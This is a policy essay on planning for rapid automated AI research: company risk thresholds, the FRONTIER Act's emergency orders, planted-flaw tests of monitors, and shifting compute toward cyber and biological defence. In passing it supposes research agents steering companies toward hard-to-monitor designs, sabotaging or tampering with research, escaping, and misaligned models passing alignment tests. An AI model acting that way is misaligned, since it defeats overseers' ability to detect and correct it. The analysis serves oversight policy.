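IFP wants CAISSI to consult AI companies, chip makers, foreign developers and outside evaluators, and to write guidelines for a period of very fast AI progress. It mainly wants government and industry to plan for the "day after" explosive growth in capabilities. IFP doesn't think today's automation justifies using such guidelines, and it isn't asking anyone to commit to them.

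The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, though IFP doesn't propose any figures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test of a company's safeguards would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is flexible, but a company that expects AI to cure most diseases could use it to justify almost any danger. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. For example, they would have to show that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, couldn't easily use the models to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders can examine such an argument more easily than a forecast of benefits, but someone still has to judge whether it is strong enough.

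IFP also wants if-then commitments, but its version is fairly weak. If a threshold were crossed, officials would only consider moving resources away from automated research, and they could take months to decide. It would be better for mild responses, such as weekly reports, to begin automatically, and for officials to use their judgement only for the more disruptive ones.

Another guideline would set the level of human oversight for automated research and for models that keep learning while people use them. Such a model may change a great deal within days of its approval, so the guideline could require a new approval after a specified gain in ability rather than after a fixed period.

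IFP also wants the guidelines to identify less risky ways of improving capabilities. Pistillo and colleagues warn, for example, that an AI agent in charge of research could steer a company towards the model designs that people find hardest to monitor. CAISSI could favour designs whose reasoning people can read, but it should review that preference often, since nobody knows which designs are safest.

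Finally, the guidelines would recommend how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. They would also explain how to move people and computing power after an alarm while keeping the companies commercially viable.

The US government has some practice setting thresholds for AI. Under an executive order from June 2026, several agencies must develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The order specifies an indicator and who assesses it,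 but participation is voluntary. It is also designed around a model's release, so it is poorly suited to a research agent that a company uses only internally.

### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for automated research, but they word them quite differently. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two tests, and meeting either one is enough to reach the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a "High" and a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has separate thresholds for acceleration and full automation.

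| Company | Threshold for the pace of progress | Threshold for replacing people | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Ambitious security projects, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and reviewed risk reports |
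| OpenAI | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | High: as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent | At Critical, a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially" faster than in the past | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

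A company whose pace of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold, fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, and perhaps meet Google DeepMind's, depending on what "substantially" means. Of the three companies' responses, only OpenAI's calls for a halt, but OpenAI also sets the highest threshold for the pace of progress.

A small OpenAI poll suggests that the company's models have already passed its lower threshold, "High". Nearly all the researchers polled preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help, and the poll question was very close to the "High" definition.

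### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its August risk report, Anthropic said its progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2". METR later saw the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic was making nearly two years of progress in one year. The public statement was consistent with this figure but didn't show how close it was to 2.

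METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Much of the disagreement is about measurement. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks a much larger training run gave one model, Mythos, a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main evidence that Anthropic didn't redact.

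The gap between these figures is bigger than it looks. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). On the same scale, a rate of 1.97 would give a gain of about 76 times, and Ord's 1.4 only about 22 times.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether the threshold is crossed. In an early version of the threshold, Anthropic (2026) referred to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The current version compares progress with the fastest extended period in which AI contributed little to the research. Epoch AI found that frontier progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024. If Anthropic's models followed the same path, its present pace would be more than three times its earlier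 pace, and the old baseline would have made the threshold much easier to cross.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet it. Both statements can be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. If the policy had counted only observed acceleration, or had applied the threshold to each model separately, Anthropic could have reported that the threshold had not been met.

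Including expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in another version of the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's public report, and it hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

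Crossing the threshold also had no clear immediate effect. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications". On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to security and safeguards, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). These are serious steps, but nobody could have predicted the delay from the policy, which doesn't list one among its planned measures for this threshold. Amodei said the delay will continue if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, but he gave no measurable test for that.

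### A hypothetical rule with numbers

A government could write a more predictable rule. The hypothetical example below is based on the share of planted flaws that a company's monitors and reviewers miss.

| Part of the plan | Hypothetical rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of 200 planted flaws that the company misses each month |
| Threshold | More than 10% in two consecutive months |
| Who decides | Outside evaluators count the misses, and CAISSI confirms the result within 72 hours |
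| Response | A named person must approve every experiment that uses more than 1,000 chips |
| End | Less than 5% in two consecutive months |

Suppose the company misses 26 flaws in March (13%) and 24 in April (12%). CAISSI confirms the count in early May and the restriction begins. The company improves its monitors. It misses 9 flaws in June (4.5%) and 8 in July (4%), and the restriction ends after three months.

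Chance alone could set off this alarm. A company with a true miss rate of 8%, which the rule allows, has about a 12% chance of missing more than 20 of the 200 flaws in any one month. If one such month triggered the alarm, the company would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two such months in a row cuts that to about 14%.

If the restriction slows research by 10% for three months at a company that spends $10 billion a year on research, a false alarm costs about $250 million in delayed work. It could cost far more, because a company that really misses 8% of planted flaws has only about a 4% chance of scoring below 5% in any given month, and might never meet the condition for ending the restriction. The rule therefore needs a quick way to reverse a false alarm, such as a larger retest. With 1,000 planted flaws, this company would score at or below 10% about 99%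 of the time.

The harm from a missed alarm is harder to estimate. If a company misses 15% of flaws, the rule has about a 95% chance of detecting this after two months. But waiting for the second month gives a misaligned agent another month to tamper with research. If research were moving at ten times today's pace, that month would contain ten months of progress at the current rate.

One way to compare the two errors is to ask how likely a disaster must be before the restriction is worth its cost:

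$$p = \frac{\text{cost of the restriction}}{\text{harm it would prevent}}$$

If a restriction costs $250 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, it is worthwhile only when the chance of that damage is above 25%. If it would prevent $100 billion of damage, any chance above 0.25% is enough. Reasonable people can therefore set very different thresholds even when they agree about the evidence, because their estimates of the harm may differ by a factor of 100.

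Some thresholds miss dangers because they rely on the wrong indicator. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A threshold based on those tests would not be triggered by such misaligned models, however often a company ran the tests. Planting flaws in the agents' work tests the company's ability to catch bad work, which is useful even when nobody can tell whether the agents are trustworthy.

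### Responses from mild to severe

Officials would rarely use a plan with only one response, such as a halt, because few would risk stopping a leading company on uncertain evidence. A range of responses lets them act earlier.

| Response | Possible trigger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent reports | AI begins to lead every task in a line of research | Staff time |
| More human approval | Reviewers miss too many planted flaws | Agents wait for people |
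| Isolated testing | A new model is much better at AI research than the last one | Weeks without the best model |
| Limits on scaling up | Agents repeatedly escape, or tests can't show that a model is safe | Delayed training |
| Emergency order | A disaster appears imminent | The company's main work may stop |

Anthropic now uses a form of isolated testing. It bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

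At the two-month pace of OpenAI's recent Astra releases, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for roughly a quarter of its time at the frontier, and a 60-day wait would keep it out until its successor arrived. Older models could still do research in the meantime, so progress would continue, but the feedback loop would be slower. A wait is worthwhile only if people use it to study the model.

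Limits on scaling up are more disruptive because companies stay competitive by training larger models. Anthropic's delay is a voluntary example. A government could set a similar limit on the computing power used for a single training run, or on the number of chips that agents control. The limit should apply to the whole company, or the freed computing power will go to other models, as it did when OpenAI restricted Astra.

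### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which must refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it.

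Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would get a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. It could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30 days. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days, so a restriction could run for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding to renew it.

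The Secretary would have to state in each order what the company must do to end it, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke an order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These provisions are much better designed than most company policies, because they name who decides and when the response ends. But they don't fit automated research well. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the bill lets officials see a lot but act only on large events. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable, but showing that it threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property would have been hard. A company could also automate all of its research without any single disaster looking imminent.

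The bill also has a more technical gap. An order would automatically cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's weights or outputs, but it might not cover a successor that the restricted model only designed. This omission is important for automated research, though the Secretary could fix it by naming the successor in the order.

### Contingency plans and war games

Emergency powers are useful only if officials know how to use them. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare responses beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges. A contingency plan might include a draft order, the names of people at each company who can stop AI agents at night, and a list of experts with security clearance. It should also cover what to tell Congress and allied governments, and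 whether to warn China before it learns of the alarm another way.

War games can show whether such a plan works. In a war game, officials and company staff act out a crisis without knowing what will happen next. Suppose that, under the hypothetical rule, the evaluators report 26 missed flaws on a Friday afternoon. The company replies that ten were so badly made that no real reviewer would have cared. Without those ten, it missed 16 out of 190, or 8.4%, which is under the threshold. The players have to find out who settles the dispute and whether the restriction applies over the weekend. An hour later, the organisers announce that a rival is about to release a stronger model, and the company asks for an exemption.

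A few such exercises would help officials find practical problems before a real emergency, including some that are easy to miss in a written plan. For example, a company might be unable to stop its research agents without cutting off customers who share the same chips. The exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, because the organisers decide what the imaginary AI can do. Officials who rehearse only one scenario may also prepare too narrowly, so the exercises should include false alarms and cases in which the right decision is to do nothing.

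### Are thresholds too arbitrary?

No scientific fact establishes that a 10% miss rate is dangerous and a 9% rate is safe, or that Anthropic should draw its line at twofold acceleration. Any exact threshold will produce absurd cases near the boundary, as the dispute over 1.97 showed.

This objection is a good one against a single threshold that triggers a drastic response, but it is much weaker against a series of thresholds that trigger small steps. An error of a few percentage points would then change only how often a company reports or who approves an experiment. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder responses may be sensible. Letting officials decide case by case, instead of using a somewhat arbitrary number, leaves more room for lobbying.

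Thresholds can also help people with different forecasts agree. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever be fully automated gives up little by agreeing on what to do if it is. IFP hopes concrete thresholds will allow such compromises.

### Companies that move the line

Companies write their own policies and can change them when a threshold gets close. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define its next safety level in detail before reaching the current one. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job. It replaced its policy two weeks later, and under the present version it instead assesses whether models could replace its entire research staff.

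Anthropic gave a plausible reason for rewriting its rule, and its current policy has a separate standard for agents that could sabotage research. The timing doesn't prove that it was avoiding the old rule, but a company that can rewrite its promises alone will always invite this suspicion. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to their safety framework. A stronger rule would also keep the old threshold in force until an outside evaluator had reviewed the new one.

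A company can also leave the threshold unchanged but influence the measurement. It might plant flaws that are easy to find, or classify a new model as a minor update to avoid a waiting period. The people who plant and count the flaws should therefore not work for the company.

### Acting too late

Governments may respond too slowly even with a plan. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties that the bill would give a new office, including licensing verifiers, reviewing confidential reports and advising on emergency orders. The office would have 180 days to write its main rules. If AI research moved at ten times today's pace, it would make nearly five years' worth of progress in that time.

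Automatic responses are the best answer to this objection. If a company has agreed in advance to require more human approval after a bad result, the restriction can start the same day, and the slow part is deciding whether to lift it. Officials can also set thresholds early enough to allow for their own delays. If they need three months to act, the threshold must be one that is reached at least three months before the danger, which means accepting more false alarms.

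Thresholds and response plans won't help if an intelligence explosion begins at a company that isn't reporting, or if the new office has no staff. Thresholds can reduce the time governments spend arguing about what to do, but governments will still need time to hire people and pass laws.

### Emergency powers and favoured companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch. He also argues that incumbents get to write the rules for frontier companies, and that these rules shut out newcomers. Both Le Pogam, who runs a smaller AI company, and Amodei have an interest in the matter.

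The FRONTIER Act includes protections against abuse. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and justify it at a hearing. The bill would also prevent the president and other officials from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. But a government could still restrict a company by giving a different reason, as it might when imposing an export control.

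The provisional order is the most serious weakness. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would run the hearing. Unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional, no court could review the order until a final one replaced it. If the Secretary let the order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it. Amodei called a six-week delay, which is slightly shorter than 45 days, "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are only months apart. A hostile official could therefore do lasting damage to one company without ever having to defend the decision before a judge.

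Congress could fix this without making emergency orders too slow to be useful. It could let a judge review a provisional order within a week while the order stayed in force, and require the Secretary to apply the same test to every company with a comparable model. If two companies' models had the same dangerous capability and only one company received an order, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing.

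## Shifting effort toward defensive and commercial uses

IFP wants the government to plan where a company's chips and researchers would go if the company had to cut back its riskiest research. Once a company crossed a risk threshold, incentives would encourage it to move both into safety work, defences for society such as secure software and disease surveillance, or products based on existing models. The commercial work includes serving more customers and building specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

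This plan differs from a pause mainly in its commercial option, which lets the company keep earning money and gives the public more use out of existing AI. IFP also expects better defences to raise the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary. It argues that the government would not have needed to restrict Anthropic's Mythos model if defenders had been able to patch software quickly.

Fist, Khan and colleagues propose pacing in IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but they aren't certain its benefits outweigh its downsides, especially if the government carries it out badly.

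### Where the idea comes from

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters, and that people should speed up protective ones and delay dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. For example, a vaccine does far more good if it exists before an engineered virus than if it arrives a year after. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, promoted a related idea called "d/acc", where the d stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. Buterin put more weight on building defences than on delaying dangerous technologies.

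Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Shaping the AI Revolution*, recommended some of the same policies out of concern for innovation. He wanted officials to look for an engineering fix before writing a rule, and to make society less vulnerable to attack. He also wanted AI to spread widely, partly because people discover a technology's dangers by using it. IFP adds a risk threshold that would trigger such policies.

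### A company with 100,000 chips

A hypothetical company shows how an incentive might work. It has 100,000 chips this year and can't get more. It uses x thousand of them for internal research and the other y thousand for paying customers. It does its most valuable work first, so each extra chip is worth less than the one before. In dollars a year, the last chip in each use is worth:

$$v_{\text{research}} = 40{,}000 - 250x \qquad v_{\text{customers}} = 35{,}000 - 250y$$

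The research value is the company's guess about future profits, and the customer value is revenue it can collect now. If the last chip were worth more in one use than in the other, the company could gain by moving chips to that use. It therefore assigns 60,000 chips to research and 40,000 to customers, where the last chip in either use is worth $25,000. IFP says the leading real companies also favour research, now using more computing power to develop their next models than to serve customers.

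Now suppose the government offers $5,000 a year for each chip that serves customers. The company moves 10,000 chips to serving customers, leaving 50,000 in each use. If the government pays for all 50,000 customer chips, it spends $250 million a year, or $25,000 for each chip that moved. If it pays only for chips above the original 40,000, the same shift costs $50 million a year. The government would have to set that baseline using a period before the company knew about the offer. Otherwise, the company could first move chips away from customers, then collect more money for moving them back.

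Revenue is a bigger problem. The 10,000 chips earn about $237.5 million from customers, and the cheaper subsidy adds $50 million. At $25,000 a chip, the total would rent 11,500 more chips the following year. If the company put them all into research, it would have 61,500 research chips, more than it started with.

A company wouldn't necessarily spend all its new revenue this way, and a year's delay is useful if other people spend the year building defences. But an incentive alone can't guarantee more than a delay. The government would also need to limit the number of chips used for the risky activity while the company remained over the threshold. Limiting the percentage wouldn't work, because if the company grew to 140,000 chips, a 50% limit would allow it to use 70,000 of them and expand its risky research.

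### How each tool changes the choice

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments offer tax incentives, computing power, advance market commitments and prizes where companies have too little reason to do safety work or build beneficial products. IFP would also use research contracts. Neither group provides evidence of how a frontier AI company would respond, so the case for each tool depends mostly on how it works elsewhere.

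A research contract pays for a specific job, but using such contracts to change a company's priorities would be expensive. In the example, 10,000 research chips are worth about $262.5 million a year to the company, more than three times the $84 million IFP wants for CAISI's entire budget.

A compute subsidy provides chips, or credit to use them, for a stated purpose. Suppose an AI company uses 4,000 of its own chips for safety work and the government gives it another 3,000. The company could move 3,000 of its own chips to capability research and still report 4,000 on safety, so the subsidy would in effect have supported capability research. To avoid this, officials could require the company to keep using 4,000 of its own chips for safety, or they could give the computing power to someone else. IFP's proposed Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source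 code, would give free computing power and AI security tools to defenders of critical infrastructure. Those defenders are safer recipients because they usually have no frontier model to train.

Prizes pay only for success and suit problems with a clear goal but no obvious best approach. IFP cites ZPrize, an industry-funded contest that awarded more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Average speeds rose 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, and by as much as 150-fold in one category. But a few million dollars is unlikely to change the plans of a company that spends billions on research. Prizes would mostly bring in new people, which would help with technology for verifying how others use AI chips, since IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

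A tax incentive lowers the price of a whole category of work. With a 20% credit, $100 million of safety research would cost a company $80 million. Officials don't have to choose projects, so the policy is easy to expand. However, a company can claim the credit for work it would have done anyway, and it has a strong reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. The credit is also worth little to a company with no taxable profit unless the government pays it in cash.

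An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at an agreed price if someone develops it. IFP wants the government's biomedical development agency to make such commitments for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. A partial precedent is the Department of Energy's $2.5 billion programme that acts as a guaranteed customer for new power lines, which IFP reports has supported nearly 1,000 miles of them. For AI, the government could promise to buy software for hospitals or water systems that comes with a proof of its security. This would make defensive products more profitable without asking a company to give up revenue, but officials would have to specify the right product in advance.

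### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

Cybersecurity is the best current test of whether AI can strengthen defences. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to Mythos so they can find flaws in their software before attackers do. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of what it finds.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that, as of 2 November, the ledger showed 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project. On that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of 5,083 reported flaws. The summary that Anthropic (2026) published with the ledger lists 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. The reason for the difference in fixes is unclear.

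The gap between reports and fixes has been growing. On 22 May, Anthropic's figures were 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Between then and the higher November count, Anthropic sent about 150 new reports a week and maintainers fixed about 23 bugs a week. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is smaller because some reports are wrong or duplicate others. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check.

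A model can search thousands of files at once, but each fix depends on people. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. The maintainer then has to write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* (The Indian Express) reports that serious flaws take about two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

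Poor reports make the queue longer. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports they assessed or began to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Mythos's severity ratings can also be too high. Among 27 flaws with public identifiers, it rated eight as critical, but outside scorers and maintainers agreed with only one of those ratings, so a maintainer who followed them would often start with the wrong flaw.

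VulnCheck, a security company, goes too far in calling the results "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without listing the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic reports that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies control their own code and pay people to repair it, which many open-source projects can't do.

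More computing power for finding flaws would therefore do little for open-source software at the moment. The government would get more protection by paying people to check reports and write patches, or by paying for AI tools that help with both. Security managers seem to agree. The software company Echo surveyed more than 80 of them in July, and 37% said their biggest problem was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to make more detection their next investment.

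Defenders can also remove exposed code instead of repairing it one flaw at a time. Removing it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Claude found that OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, let strangers reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before checking whether the feature was switched on. The developers' fix put about 20% of the program's code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*.

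### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program can't break a stated rule, whatever permitted input it receives. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

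Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. No fuzz test can try every input, so Claude turned the tests into precise rules and wrote proofs that the programs obeyed them. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one that appeared only with an image file of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed the bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

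This method could relieve the shortage of human reviewers because it uses a separate checker. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. A maintainer who receives corrected code with a valid proof has much less to check than one who receives a warning.

However, the proofs cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, one type of processor, running in a simulated Linux environment, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. They also guarantee only that a program follows the rules someone has written down. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that people can't foresee everything that might go wrong once a program is in use, so even verified software may let attackers in.

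A later Anthropic experiment shows how much those written rules matter. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old source code containing 21 known logic bugs, where software breaks a rule it should follow. The model found eight by reasoning through informal proofs when it had to work out the rules itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). This was a small test, and newer models recognised many of the older bugs from memory. But it suggests a good use for a research contract. The government could pay experts to write down what the software in power stations and hospitals must never do, then let AI do most of the proving.

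### Why biological defence is harder

AI can speed up almost every step of software defence, but it can speed up only part of biological defence.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| How an attack spreads | Attackers copy the same code to many targets | A virus multiplies in each person it infects |
| What holds attackers back | Skill, time and access | Mostly information and hands-on laboratory knowledge |
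| What holds defenders back | People to check, write and install patches | Factories, supplies, trials and people to deliver treatment |
| What AI can speed up | Finding flaws, writing patches and proving code safe | Detecting a new disease and designing a vaccine |

Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people, and the number doubles every two weeks. A vaccine takes ten weeks to design and another 20 to test, manufacture and distribute. With no other controls, the virus will have infected about 3.3 million people by the time the vaccine arrives in week 30. If AI cuts the design time almost to zero, the vaccine arrives in week 20, after about 100,000 infections. If the government also halves the remaining time by keeping factories and trial sites ready, the vaccine arrives in week ten, after about 3,200 infections.

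IFP recommends this kind of standby manufacturing, along with stockpiles of respirators and equipment that kills germs in the air. It also wants companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. It recommends that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spend $80 million a year looking for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients. Most of this requires public money and physical equipment, and moving chips out of AI research wouldn't provide either. IFP's reallocation plan is therefore much better suited to cybersecurity than to biological defence. The government would have to build most biological defences separately, starting long before a company crossed a threshold.

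It is still unclear how much AI helps a beginner make a biological weapon. IFP says the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, although models have since improved on every biology benchmark. The government doesn't need to settle that question before paying for factories and stockpiles, since they would also help in a natural pandemic.

### Tools that also help attackers

A model that finds flaws for defenders can usually find them for attackers. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to build working attacks, with five attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in 250 attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack because each attempt started from a known crash and the researchers had removed some of Firefox's protections. But Anthropic also turned a known Linux flaw into an attack that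 takes full control of a computer, in less than a day and for under $2,000.

The usual reply is that defenders can use new models first. IFP estimates that Chinese and freely downloadable models are about eight months behind the frontier, so American defenders could use a new model for about eight months before attackers got an equivalent. If AI's cyber abilities double every five months, as IFP estimates, the frontier model would be about three times as capable as the models attackers could get. Oracle or Mozilla could make good use of that lead, but an open-source project with years of repairs waiting would benefit much less. One reassuring sign is that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic.

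Selling AI to more customers can also put dangerous abilities in more hands. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). A company that crossed a threshold therefore shouldn't rush to release its newest internal model. IFP mostly avoids this problem by asking companies to spread existing capabilities. Vetted professionals could have more access than the public, as they already do in Anthropic's programme for security specialists. However, limiting access gives the company a larger private advantage, which adds to the risk of concentrated power.

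Officials should favour defences that still help after everyone knows about them, such as proving that a program can't crash or removing exposed code. An attacker learns little from such a proof, whereas a list of unfixed flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Some defensive work also makes AI better at research. For example, developers teach a model to prove that software is correct by rewarding it for successful proofs, and this training builds skills in logic and programming that are valuable in AI research.

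Officials can't exclude all such work, but they can reduce the overlap by paying companies to use existing models rather than train new ones. For example, Claude can verify a hospital's software without anyone training a successor. The government could also favor work that is hard to turn into a better model, such as testing human reviewers or repairing old code. If a safety project requires a large new training run, the company should count that run towards any limit on capability research.

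### Rivals who don't follow

Applying the same threshold and incentives to every American company would keep domestic rivals from gaining ground, but Chinese companies could still use the time to catch up.

If research slows in proportion to its chips, moving 10,000 of the American company's 60,000 chips away from research, as in the example, would slow it by roughly a sixth, or two months a year. A rival eight months behind that kept working at the company's old pace would catch up in about four years. It would take longer if automation had already made the company much faster than its rival, and less time if the rival was automating its research as well.

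To gain more time, IFP would tighten export controls. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment could raise this to well over 100 times. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add about seven months to the lead, according to an industry estimate that IFP cites. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case, but that depends on several difficult policies all working, so it would be unwise to plan around it.

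Defensive work is useful whatever rivals do. A hospital with secure software is safer from attacks that use Chinese or American AI models, and from ordinary criminals. If China refuses to slow down, there is more reason to move resources into American defences and less reason to move them just to delay research.

### Moved or merely relabelled

Any incentive for safety or defence gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety or defence. The table shows two ways the hypothetical company, with 60,000 research chips, might respond to a subsidy for defensive work, in thousands of chips.

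| | Before | Real shift | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as capability research | 56 | 46 | 46 |
| Reported as safety or defence | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Actually used for capability research | 56 | 46 | 56 |

A company's reported totals look the same whether it shifts effort to subsidized work or has the same people run the same experiments under a new name. To tell the difference, officials would need records of individual projects from before the government announced the subsidy. Without such records, a rise in the 6% of research computing power that Anthropic gives to safety would be weak evidence of a real shift.

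Outside reviewers could also check a random sample of the projects that a company has newly classified as defensive, without seeing the company's labels. If they judged 20 out of 50 to be capability research, about 40% of the claimed shift would be doubtful, and the government could reduce its payment. A method used in Anthropic's flaw ledger could stop companies from rewriting their records. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that outsiders can later confirm that it hasn't changed the details. Companies could likewise publish hashes of their project plans before they learn which work will qualify for a subsidy.

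Officials should also check whether the shift has had the expected effects. If a company really has moved a sixth of its research chips, the risky projects should run fewer experiments, and its models should probably improve more slowly than they otherwise would. For defensive work, the number of flaws found is a poor measure, as Glasswing has shown. Anthropic considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take time to appear. The number of computers that have installed them would be an even better measure.

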